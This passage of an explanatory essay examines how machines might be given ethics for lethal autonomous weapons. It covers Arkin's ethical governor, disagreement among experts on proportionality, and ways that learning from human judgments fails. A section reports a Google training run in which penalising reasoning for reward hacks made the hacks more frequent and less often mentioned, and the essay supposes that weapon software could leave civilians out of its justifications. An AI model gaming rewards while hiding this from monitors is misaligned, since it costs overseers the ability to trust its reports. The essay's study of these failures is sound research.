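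The team chose the numbers arbitrarily and said so, so it is fairer to criticize the structure. The adaptor compares a strike's results with the robot's prediction, and if the strike kills ten civilians exactly as predicted, the comparison adds no guilt. The mission's importance also reduces guilt twice, by raising the number of deaths that count as justified and through the factor a. Finally, the adaptor depends on someone counting the dead. In the example, soldiers nearby did so, but a drone alone over a town might never detect the people it had killed.

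None of this is learning in the modern sense, because after the first strike the helicopter has fewer weapons but is no better at predicting civilian harm. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not built it. They also decided against machine learning for the ethical components for the time being, because they wanted operators to be able to inspect every change to the rules.

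### Facts the rules take for granted

A rule against attacking the wounded protects a wounded man only if the software records that he is wounded. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately, though they acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors and faster processing to solve the problem eventually.

The governor has one sensible safeguard. If the robot is not certain enough about a target, it can move to get a better view instead of shooting. But once its certainty passes the threshold, any remaining doubt no longer affects the calculation. With a threshold of 90%, the logic treats a man identified as a fighter with 91% certainty exactly like one identified with 99.9%.

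Counting civilians is at least as hard. A camera may show three people in a street and miss twenty in the house beside it. A search for the release point that endangers the fewest counted civilians will tend to favour points near those it failed to count, so a more thorough search can make the result worse when the count is poor. For a weapon used in towns, this is a more serious objection than any flaw in the logic, because rewriting the rules cannot fix it.

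### A proof that some questions have no general answer

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that even perfect information would not always enable a machine to choose correctly. In its main thought experiment, an engineer who may be disloyal delivers software for a railway switch, together with its source code. A robot must detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. There is one right choice and the robot has all the relevant information, yet no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

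The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect checker could always answer this question, someone could write a new program that takes any program's code as input and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. The new program would then run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. When the new program is given its own code, the checker's answer about it must be wrong, so no perfect checker can exist.

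Englert and colleagues apply this result to the railway. For any program, they describe switch software that simulates the program for one step per character of input and misdirects the train only if the program stops within those steps. Some input causes a crash if and only if the program eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether switch software can cause a crash could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In their military version, drones inspect the driving software of suspicious vehicles and must use deadly force only if it is malicious.

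The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on most weapons because it concerns the worst case, and Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare and artificial. Arkin's governor checks a finite list of true or false statements, so it can always finish checking. A robot can also hold fire whenever it can't complete a check. It would then sometimes fail to stop a malicious vehicle, which is consistent with the theorem, but it would not have to kill anyone on a guess. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a soldier, since Englert and colleagues don't claim that people could do better.

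The argument is more useful for deciding how to approve weapon software. No general checker can certify every program, so Englert and colleagues want manufacturers to supply their software with a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. This is a good demand, but such a proof cannot show that the specification reflects IHL or that the sensors work. Englert and colleagues also oppose developing these weapons at all, and fear that governments might excuse unlawful killings as "provably unavoidable".

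### Changing one line of code

A working set of ethical rules may also be easy to reverse. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) with two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played an assistant that had this information and could walk to or point to either button, or do nothing.

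About once a second, the assistant predicted where each of its five options would leave both robots. It then scored each robot's final position by its distance d from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and rises to almost 1 a metre away from it. The ethical version of the assistant chose the option with the highest score for the "person". When the person headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved and pointed to the right one.

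Vanderelst and Winfield then made two more versions by changing the single line that determined whose score counted, leaving the prediction software the same. When the assistant maximised its own score, it went to the correct button itself and ignored the person. When it maximised the negative of the person's score, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was heading for the right one.

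In this small, simple experiment, the "person" was a robot that followed every pointing gesture, and the published traces show three repetitions of each situation. But the result depends more on the structure of the code than on the number of trials, and Arkin's governor has a similar weakness. Someone could switch off one of its prohibitions, or reverse its search so that it looks for the release point with the most civilian harm. The design required two-key permission to change the stored laws of war, which helps against a rogue operator but not against a government that wants the change.

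A small edit that nobody outside the force can see, such as a higher limit on acceptable deaths, is probably a greater danger than an army using an ethical robot to massacre civilians, since an army that intends a massacre doesn't need the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their rules with a secure server, but doubt this would stop determined designers and conclude that legislation is necessary.

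### From written rules to learned ones

Arkin told Robohub that the logic in much of his work did not have to be deep because the rules are "so explicit in many cases". Some rules are, but even these have exceptions. The prototype's ban on attacking hospitals had no exceptions, but under the Geneva Conventions a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to harm the enemy and ignore a warning. A programmer can add this exception, but the robot must then establish who is using the hospital, why, and whether anyone has warned them and given them enough time to comply.

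Later attempts to formalise military ethics replaced some strict rules with scores. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes a program that compares the "relative evil" of two courses of action, and identifies a trade-off between simple inputs and reliable outputs. A commander can enter a few numbers quickly, but those numbers may leave out what makes the case difficult. In *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) built a model of "relative ethical violation" from ethical principles and then calibrated it. Calibration generally means adjusting a model's numbers to fit reference cases.

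Calibrating the weights is better than having a designer make them up. But a relative score can rank one attack as less bad than another when both are unlawful, a problem the governor avoids. These models were also meant to inform people's decisions, so they don't specify what a weapon should do when nobody is there to reject both options.

Doubts about using rules are older than any of these systems. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* recounts Roger Clarke's suggestion, based on Isaac Asimov's robot stories, that engineers might conclude that rules are not an effective way to build robots that must behave morally. For weapons, the first difficulty is recognizing what a person is doing. Nobody can define in pixels everything that distinguishes a man surrendering from one reaching for a pistol, but a program can learn some of the difference from labelled images.

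Words such as "excessive" create a similar problem, because a programmer who writes the rule by hand has to invent a number. Fitting the number to many human judgments seems more defensible, provided that the judgments are good. But it loses some of what Arkin wanted from written rules, because an operator cannot read a learned model before a mission the way they can read a list of prohibitions.

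## Where ethical training data would come from and how far people agree

Before a program can learn from human judgments, someone has to collect them and attach each one to a case as a label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for a particular strike. Labels for humane targeting could come from existing documents, records of real operations, or people asked to rate cases. All three sources have large gaps, and experts disagree widely about proportionality, the judgment designers find hardest to write down as a rule.

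### Treaties, orders and legal advice

Treaties and military manuals have more authority than any other ethical input, but they are mostly rules, with few worked cases. Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the treaties do not define the key terms of proportionality and that courts have done little to explain them. Wright reviewed commentaries, scholarship and case law on the word "excessive" and concluded that nobody can define it.

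The rules may also fit modern wars badly. Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the delegates who negotiated the Additional Protocols did not design the protections for wars in which fighters are hard to tell from civilians and states rely heavily on air power, and that they repeatedly acknowledged this. If he is right, a machine could learn the treaties perfectly and still cause many civilian deaths in a town.

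Gubrud suggested in 2012 that commanders have little besides examples and judicial precedents to guide them on what is excessive, and that these could be coded as a database for machines. The database would be small because the courts have explained so little.

Rules of engagement are more specific about who may fire at what. But they set one government's policy for one operation, often for political reasons, and can be stricter than the law. A model trained on them would learn that policy and keep applying it after the government changed it.

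Written legal advice on past strikes is probably the best of the existing documents, because it combines a real case, what people knew beforehand, and a reasoned opinion. But armed forces publish very little of it, and it covers only attacks that a commander wanted to make and planned early enough for a lawyer to see. It would therefore be of little use in training a system to respond when a man suddenly drops his rifle.

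### Records of strikes

Strike records help predict harm. In its report on a 2016 expert meeting about proportionality, the ICRC quotes a US military instruction that describes collateral damage estimation as a mix of empirical data, probability, historical observations and modelling. But an estimate that a bomb will kill four people does not settle whether four deaths are excessive.

The record would need to include both the expected military advantage and the civilian harm, and few people know both. Townley notes in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* that outside critics often lack the military's internal targeting data and therefore judge attacks by their effects. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* adds that outsiders struggle to identify or measure the advantage a commander expected.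 Even the military, which knows what advantage it expected, may not know whom it killed.

Even a well-documented strike can be hard to label. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft fired two bombs at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia and hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people. NATO's commander said the pilot saw the train less than a second before the first bomb hit. A German analyst, Ekkehard Wenz, studied the cockpit video and argued that the crew had considerably longer. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds, even on Wenz's figures. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but all agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. If engineers took their labels from official outcomes, the data would record this case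 as "no violation found" and omit the committee's disagreement.

Past strikes also reflect dangers that an AWS does not face. For part of the same campaign, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of air defences, and the committee accepted that crews may have been unable to verify targets with the naked eye from that height. It found nothing inherently unlawful in flying that high. But a drone with no crew has much less reason to do so, so it should not learn from those records that checking a target from that distance is enough.

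### Decisions not to fire

Another objection to operational data is that it captures few acts of restraint. A strike leaves one fewer bomb in the inventory, a damage assessment and perhaps an investigation. When a soldier sees a limping man through a rifle sight and lets him go, there is usually no record. Training data drawn from these records would contain far more examples of killing than of sparing.

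Suppose soldiers at a set of checkpoints face 100 doubtful approaches, and they fire in 40 and hold fire in 60. If the army reports all 40 shootings but only 6 of the decisions to hold fire, the data will contain 46 cases. The soldiers fired in 87% of those cases, more than twice the true rate of 40%.

Nobody counts the unreported decisions to hold fire, so engineers would have to guess what fraction the army had recorded. If they knew it was one in ten, they could count each recorded decision ten times. The recorded decisions would also differ from the unrecorded ones. A lawyer's veto of an air strike produces paperwork, but a private who spares someone files no report and may not want his sergeant to know.

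The objection is weaker for planned air strikes, where staff can keep the proposals they reject, and for drones that record video throughout a flight. But a video in which nobody fires doesn't show why. The crew may have recognised a surrender, lost the target behind a tree, or wanted to save the missile for something else. It is also hard to label the decision right or wrong, because troops sometimes check who was killed in a strike but seldom find out whether a man they spared was a fighter.

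On the whole, the objection is sound for infantry and for merciful acts, but elsewhere the problem can be partly fixed. For example, armed forces could ask drone crews to record each decision to hold fire and the reason for it. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, hopes that future weapons will learn from their own operations and improve so much that human supervision might make civilian deaths more likely. Such a weapon would have the same gap in its data, because it might record the results of its strikes but would rarely have data on what would have happened if it had made the strikes it declined.

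### The reasonable commander

If existing records are too limited, engineers can write cases and ask people to judge them, but they have to decide whose judgment counts. For proportionality, the usual legal answer is the "reasonable military commander". An attack fails this test if such a commander, with the information available at the time, would have expected excessive civilian harm. A commander who reasonably believed a building was empty has not broken the rule, even if a family turned out to be inside.

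The ICTY committee recommended this test in its 2000 report, after explaining why proportionality is hard to apply. Some cases are easy. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may attack an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. In cases between these, someone has to assign relative values to lives and military gains. The committee expected human rights lawyers and experienced commanders to assign different values. It also expected commanders with different doctrines, combat experience or national military histories to disagree in some close cases. But it thought that reasonable commanders would agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

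Wright describes a continuing split among lawyers over whether the test depends on what the particular commander thought, what a reasonable commander would have thought, or some mixture of the two. In *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, Bohrer observes that reasonable commanders often weigh the same clear facts differently, and that the law was designed for flexibility over consistency.

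This makes the test an awkward source of labels. If two reasonable commanders can reach opposite answers from the same facts, both answers may be lawful, and a data set with one correct label per case misrepresents the law. The reasonable commander is also not simply the average one. If an army had grown careless about civilians, a poll of its officers would reflect that carelessness rather than what a reasonable commander would decide.

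Raters must also ignore how the attack turned out, which is difficult once they know. Broude and Levy (2019) ran an experiment to test whether knowing the outcome biases how lay people, legal experts and people with field experience judge a military decision. Anyone collecting labels could avoid the problem by hiding the outcome from raters, which is easy with invented cases but much harder with famous real ones.

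### An experiment on experts

A team of philosophers, political scientists and a statistician has tested how far experts agree on proportionality. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the results in the European Journal of International Law. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) is an earlier, longer account in Hebrew.

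The 1,483 participants included 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Everyone read about an invented war in which country B had unjustly invaded country A. A's army could attack B's general headquarters, for considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, for tactical value. Both stood next to densely populated areas, and the chance to attack would probably be gone the next day.

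Participants first judged whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. Those who judged it legitimate could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible for almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also decline to answer. The table shows the numbers they named.

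| Target and group | People who named a number | Median | Middle half of answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: academics | 66 | 125 | 50 to 500 | 2,027 |
| Headquarters: officers | 99 | 50 | 30 to 200 | 11,448 |
| Headquarters: US public | 196 | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 53,393 |
| Air base: academics | 69 | 50 | 15 to 100 | 527 |
| Air base: officers | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 | 30,888 |
| Air base: US public | 160 | 40 | 12 to 100 | 90,259 |

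The experts understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, which the public did not reliably do. But they disagreed on how many deaths were acceptable. Of the academics who gave a number, a quarter would have accepted at most 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter 500 or more.

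Statman and colleagues set a modest standard for agreement, requiring only that the gap between the upper and lower quartiles be no larger than the median. When they divided the academics and officers by nationality, every group failed it for both targets. For the headquarters, the gap ranged from 1.15 times the median among non-American academics to 5.43 times among American officers.

Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Academics and officers had the same median for the air base, but academics were more permissive for the headquarters. This is some evidence against the ICTY committee's guess about human rights lawyers and commanders, though only about half of the academics worked in law, and specialists in the law of war are not necessarily human rights lawyers.

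Answers varied a lot by nationality. American academics and officers named higher numbers of acceptable civilian deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, which the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* calls the most interesting finding. The two armies teach the same legal rule, but a weapon trained on the judgments of one army's officers would probably behave differently from one trained on the other's, even though both would be trained on expert labels.

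The team also checked whether irrelevant details changed the answers. They varied the order of the two targets, told some participants that the attack would kill about 30 people, and told some that it was already over. They report that these details had some influence on academics and the public but none on officers. The evidence for this is weak, since even the effect of order on academics was significant only at the 10% level.

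The experiment is a limited guide to training data. Only 66 of the 289 academics named a number for the headquarters, so the table leaves out most of them, including anyone who thought no civilian death was acceptable. The descriptions of military value were also vague. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the study, thinks the answers varied partly because participants imagined different advantages, and partly because the rule is vague and moral intuitions conflict. Better descriptions would presumably reduce the first kind of variation.

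In other ways the task was easier than real targeting. Participants could ignore injuries and damaged infrastructure, although the proportionality rule counts injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Real cases also involve indirect harm, and raters who disagree about how much of it counts will disagree even more about the total. Experts at the ICRC's 2016 meeting disagreed about this. When an attack would drive families from their homes, for example, some counted the displacement itself, while others counted it only if it would foreseeably lead to death or injury, as it might in freezing weather. One expert would have counted only harm that follows from the attack in a single causal step.

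Labels on individual strikes also leave out harm that builds up over many attacks. The ICTY committee doubted that a series of lawful strikes could together amount to a crime simply because they accumulated, but it accepted that one might weigh all the civilian victims of a campaign against its goals.

Amichai Cohen, another law professor who commented on the study, rejects the search for a number. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He notes that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive civilian harm alone. In the few convictions for breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take all precautions. This is a reasonable account of how courts work, but it does not help a designer much, because a weapon with no human in or on the loop may encounter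 civilians no one planned for and will then either attack or not.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

Surveys of the public look worse still as a source of labels. About a quarter of the American public sample did not accept that an enemy headquarters in wartime was a legitimate target, compared with 3% of the officers. Averaging the answers can also mislead. In the table, a few enormous numbers pulled the public's mean for the air base above 90,000 deaths, while the median was 40. Surveys might still have some value as evidence of public conscience, subject to Sparrow's doubts about polls.

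### Random error and disagreement about values

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask more people. Whether it works depends on why they disagree.

As a hypothetical, two officers each label 100 invented strikes as acceptable or unacceptable, and they agree on 70. Assume that every case has one right answer, that both officers make mistakes at the same rate e, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so:

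(1 − e)² + e² = 0.70

e = (1 − √0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.18

Each officer mislabels about 18 cases in 100. (The equation has a second solution, 0.82, which would mean that both officers are usually wrong.) Agreement does not guarantee a correct label, because both officers will be wrong on about 3 of the 70 cases on which they agree.

Under these assumptions, adding raters quickly makes the majority label more reliable. With three raters, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the probability of that is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 9%. With five raters it falls to about 5%, and with nine to a little over 1%. If the officers' errors come from tiredness or haste, the army can get better labels by paying for more ratings of each case.

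Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all nine officers judge from the same photograph, and it does not show the people inside a house, they will all make the same mistake, and adding a tenth officer with the same photograph will not help.

Now suppose that both officers always apply their own standards correctly, but one accepts more civilian deaths for a given military advantage than the other. Because of this difference, they disagree on 30 of the 100 cases. They still agree on 70, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this situation from the first. But it makes no sense here to say that each officer errs 18% of the time, because there is no agreed answer to measure errors against.

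Adding raters then measures more precisely what most officers in an army think. If 60% of them hold the permissive standard, a panel of three will give the permissive answer in about 65% of the disputed cases, and a panel of 101 in about 98%. In an army where 60% hold the strict standard, a panel of 101 will give the strict answer just as reliably, so the label still depends on which army the engineers asked.

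Engineers can partly separate random answers from differences in values by giving raters the same cases again some weeks later. People who answer at random will often contradict themselves, while people with different values will mostly repeat their answers. The national differences that Statman and colleagues found seem to reflect values or military culture more than carelessness. But each participant judged each target only once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining variation was random.

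Where people disagree about values, someone has to choose a standard, and it is better for a government to choose it openly than for engineers to choose it by accident through the raters they recruit. Kremnitzer suggests a useful check on national bias, which is to ask people how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage.

Experts are more dependable in extreme cases. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan believe that experts can reliably recognise clearly excessive harm, and suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind. Designers could use labels for those cases to teach a weapon some attacks it must never make. For the wide range of cases in between, they could have it hold fire whenever the raters disagreed. The two researchers consider a similar policy for armies and see a moral drawback, since holding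 back can leave an enemy free to carry out unjust attacks of its own. They would limit the policy to conflicts that do not threaten the state's existence.

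## How a machine learns from ethical inputs and how the learning fails

Once engineers have labels for at least some cases, they need a method for training the machine to act on them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 machines designed to take ethics into account. It builds on a 2005 division between top-down designs, which start from rules or a theory, as Arkin's governor did, bottom-up designs, which learn from cases, and hybrids, which do both.

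Engineers can use cases to train a weapon to copy people's actions, infer people's values from those actions, or score actions the way people rank them. They can also write principles that the training process applies to thousands of cases. All of these methods can work well on familiar cases.

Between 2000 and 2022, researchers described the main ways that learning from ethical inputs fails, using proofs, simple games and models that are now old. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found some of the same problems in much stronger models.

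### Copying what people did

Imitation is the simplest method. Engineers collect records that pair a situation with the choice someone made in it. For a drone, the situation might be a few seconds of video, and the crew's choice might be to attack, hold fire or move for a better view. Engineers then train a model as they would on labelled images, using the recorded choice as the label. In use, the drone does what the model predicts a crew would have done.

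A program that learns by imitation has no standard of right conduct apart from the records, so it copies abuses too. If crews in one province routinely fired on people who ran from aircraft, the program will learn that running is a reason to attack. Engineers can remove abuses from the data only if somebody recognised them as abuses. Missing records can also mislead the program. In the earlier checkpoint example, they raised the apparent share of shootings from 40% to 87%, so a program that always took the likelier choice would fire at every one of those approaches if it could not tell them apart.

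Programs that imitate crews are also prone to compounding error. The records contain only situations that competent crews got into. A small mistake can put the program in a situation no crew would have been in, where it has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a drone makes 100 decisions per flight and has a 1% chance of going wrong at each. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it makes one bad decision per flight on average. If it never recovers, every decision after the first mistake is also bad, and the expected number is:

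(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

The same error rate per decision therefore produces 37 times as many bad decisions. While mistakes are still rare, doubling the flight's length roughly quadruples the number of bad decisions, a reason to be wary of imitation in a weapon that stays in the air for hours.

The usual remedy is to let the program act, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the answers. This works in a simulator or on unarmed flights, but less well for the aftermath of a real strike, which a simulator may represent badly.

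### Inferring what people value

Movements copied from human crews may be useless in a new place, but the values behind them might still apply. If crews regularly fly a longer route to avoid a school, a machine that has learned why could also avoid a playground.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover those values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after them, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The inverse method starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. Engineers then train the machine to maximise that function.

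Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. To choose among the candidates, they preferred simple reward functions under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

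Suppose a sniper sees the limping man and doesn't fire. The sniper may have felt mercy, wanted to save ammunition, or feared giving away a hidden position. All three explanations fit the record, but they have different implications for a drone that has plenty of ammunition and no position to hide. More data can help distinguish them. If the same sniper also spares people when ammunition is plentiful and the position is already known, mercy becomes a more likely explanation.

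Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) found a problem that more data cannot fix. Their paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Behaviour then depends both on what someone values and on how well they pursue it. If π is the behaviour, R the reward function and p the way the person turns values into actions, then:

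π = p(R)

Someone who always takes the best action according to a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst action according to −R. A record of a soldier sparing prisoners therefore fits both a soldier who values their lives and acts sensibly, and one who wants them dead but always acts against that aim. Nobody would believe the second account, but the behaviour alone cannot rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such accounts either, because some absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one.

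In practice, engineers assume that people are roughly rational, and this often works. The assumption matters most when someone does something terrible. If a soldier shoots a man whose hands are raised, the machine could treat the shot as a misreading of the gesture or as evidence that soldiers want such men dead. An investigator could ask the soldier, but a program that has only the video depends on its designers' assumptions about human error, which are themselves an ethical input even though they don't appear in the data.

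### Learning from ranked pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two actions is better than to give either one a score. Engineers can use such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each action a number r. The standard formula connects the numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two actions have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. The larger the difference, the closer the prediction gets to certainty.

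Suppose 100 raters consider a man who has raised his hands. Action A is to hold fire and alert nearby troops, and action B is to attack him. If 90 raters prefer A, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20, so the model could set r(A) = 2.20 and r(B) = 0. Action C is to bomb the house behind him as well. If 80 raters prefer B to C, the difference is ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39, and r(C) = −1.39. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model can predict the result:

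P(A preferred to C) = σ(2.20 + 1.39) ≈ 0.97

Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the machine to take actions with high scores. This is a standard way to make language models, the programs behind chatbots, more helpful and less harmful.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to all three scores changes none of the predictions, so no score marks where an action becomes unlawful. If the drone can choose only between B and C, it will choose B and kill a man who has surrendered. Engineers can reduce this problem by always including "hold fire" as an option.

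Training can also turn a narrow majority into a fixed policy. If raters split 60 to 40 over a strike, the scores differ by only 0.41, but a machine that always chooses the highest-scoring option will follow the majority's choice every time. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on who the raters are. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) notes that human feedback varies widely with the background of the people who give it.

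The best-known failure of this method is over-optimisation. A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a machine that searches hard for high scores will find actions that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised a language model against these imitations. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, the true score R followed approximately:

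R = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from those of the original model. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the imitation's errors outweigh them. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the imitation score can keep rising. Beyond d = α/β, the answers are worse than the original model's. Larger reward models and more data made the problem less severe.

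Suppose raters watch videos of simulated strikes and prefer those in which no civilians appear. A drone trained on their rankings might learn to attack from angles at which its camera can't see civilians. Arkin's search for a release point had a similar weakness when its count of civilians was poor. Engineers could stop the training before the true score falls, but only if they knew that score, which depends on who was actually on the ground.

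### Training on written principles

Engineers can also use written principles to train a model. Anthropic, an AI company, introduced a well-known version of this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its engineers had a language model draft an answer, criticise the draft against a principle, and rewrite it. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced many of the human rankings.

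Written principles have clear advantages for training a weapon, because lawyers can read them, a government can publish them, and engineers can apply them to far more cases than officers could rate. But a principle such as "do not cause excessive civilian harm" leaves "excessive" undefined, so its meaning in practice depends on how the model doing the comparisons applies it. Any errors in how that model applies the word will recur across the whole training set.

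A clear principle can also produce the wrong behaviour, because training changes the machine only through particular cases. If two goals lead to the same actions in all of those cases, the machine may learn either one. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game, CoinRun. They rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles well, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

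The moved coin is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. In a training set for weapons, everyone who surrenders might be standing in daylight with both arms raised. The program could learn to spare people in that posture without learning to spare people who are giving up. It would pass every test that used similar images, and then attack a man lying in a ditch who could lift only one arm. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels helped a great deal. Engineers can likewise vary postures and lighting in the training set if they think of those variations beforehand.

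Another problem arises when training applies to what a model writes about its conduct. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. Models can also take shortcuts, called reward hacks, that get a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for these shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

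Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the real number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned grew from about 11 to about 46.

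Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A military developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a weapon's software writes a legal justification before each attack, and engineers penalise justifications that mention civilians near the target. The software could avoid the penalty by attacking elsewhere or by leaving the civilians out of the text. Leaving them out may be easier to learn, and it would remove the evidence an investigator would need.

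### The Delphi experiment

The best-documented attempt to train a machine on ordinary people's moral judgments is Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented the model along with a public website, which later received more than four million queries. Users typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

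The team took 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations from four existing data sets. Most of the people who made these judgments were educated white Americans doing paid online work. The team then trained a model to predict the judgments. The model had 11 billion parameters and had already received some training in common-sense questions.

On cases it had not seen, Delphi's verdict matched the human label 92.8% of the time. Without examples in their instructions, OpenAI's GPT-3 matched it 60.2% of the time and the newer GPT-4 79.5%. With examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8%. Delphi's verdicts also depended on context, not just on the presence of bad words. It returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing one to please a child. A weapon would need this kind of sensitivity to context, since the same shot can be lawful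 or criminal depending on what the target is doing.

Delphi learned quickly at first, scoring about 87% with only 0.1% of the training data, or fewer than 2,000 judgments. An army could therefore probably get a respectable average score from a modest set of labels. The remaining errors are more worrying, because an average does not show how serious they are. The journal version's examples of errors that people rarely make include one on the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

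Jiang and colleagues also checked for bias by combining 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases. The failures were most common for poor and homeless people and for people from regions in conflict, including the Middle East, and civilians in a war zone often belong to both groups. Extra training data aimed at such errors reduced the rate to 0.7%. The team also built a hybrid version that combined Delphi's verdicts with explicit rules such as "do not kill", though a weapon could not use that rule without a long list of exceptions.

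Critics objected to Delphi's training data as well as its results. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) questions whether anyone could determine what would count as a representative sample of moral situations. It also argues that the data mix moral judgments with nonmoral ones. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice, and its disapproval of a Mormon drinking coffee reflected a religious rule. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes inconsistent verdicts on money. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers.

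The criticism of the sample is especially strong when the method is applied to war. Delphi's data cover friends, families and jobs, and almost nothing about when a soldier may fire. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to predict a particular group's judgments of written cases.

### Language models and the law of war

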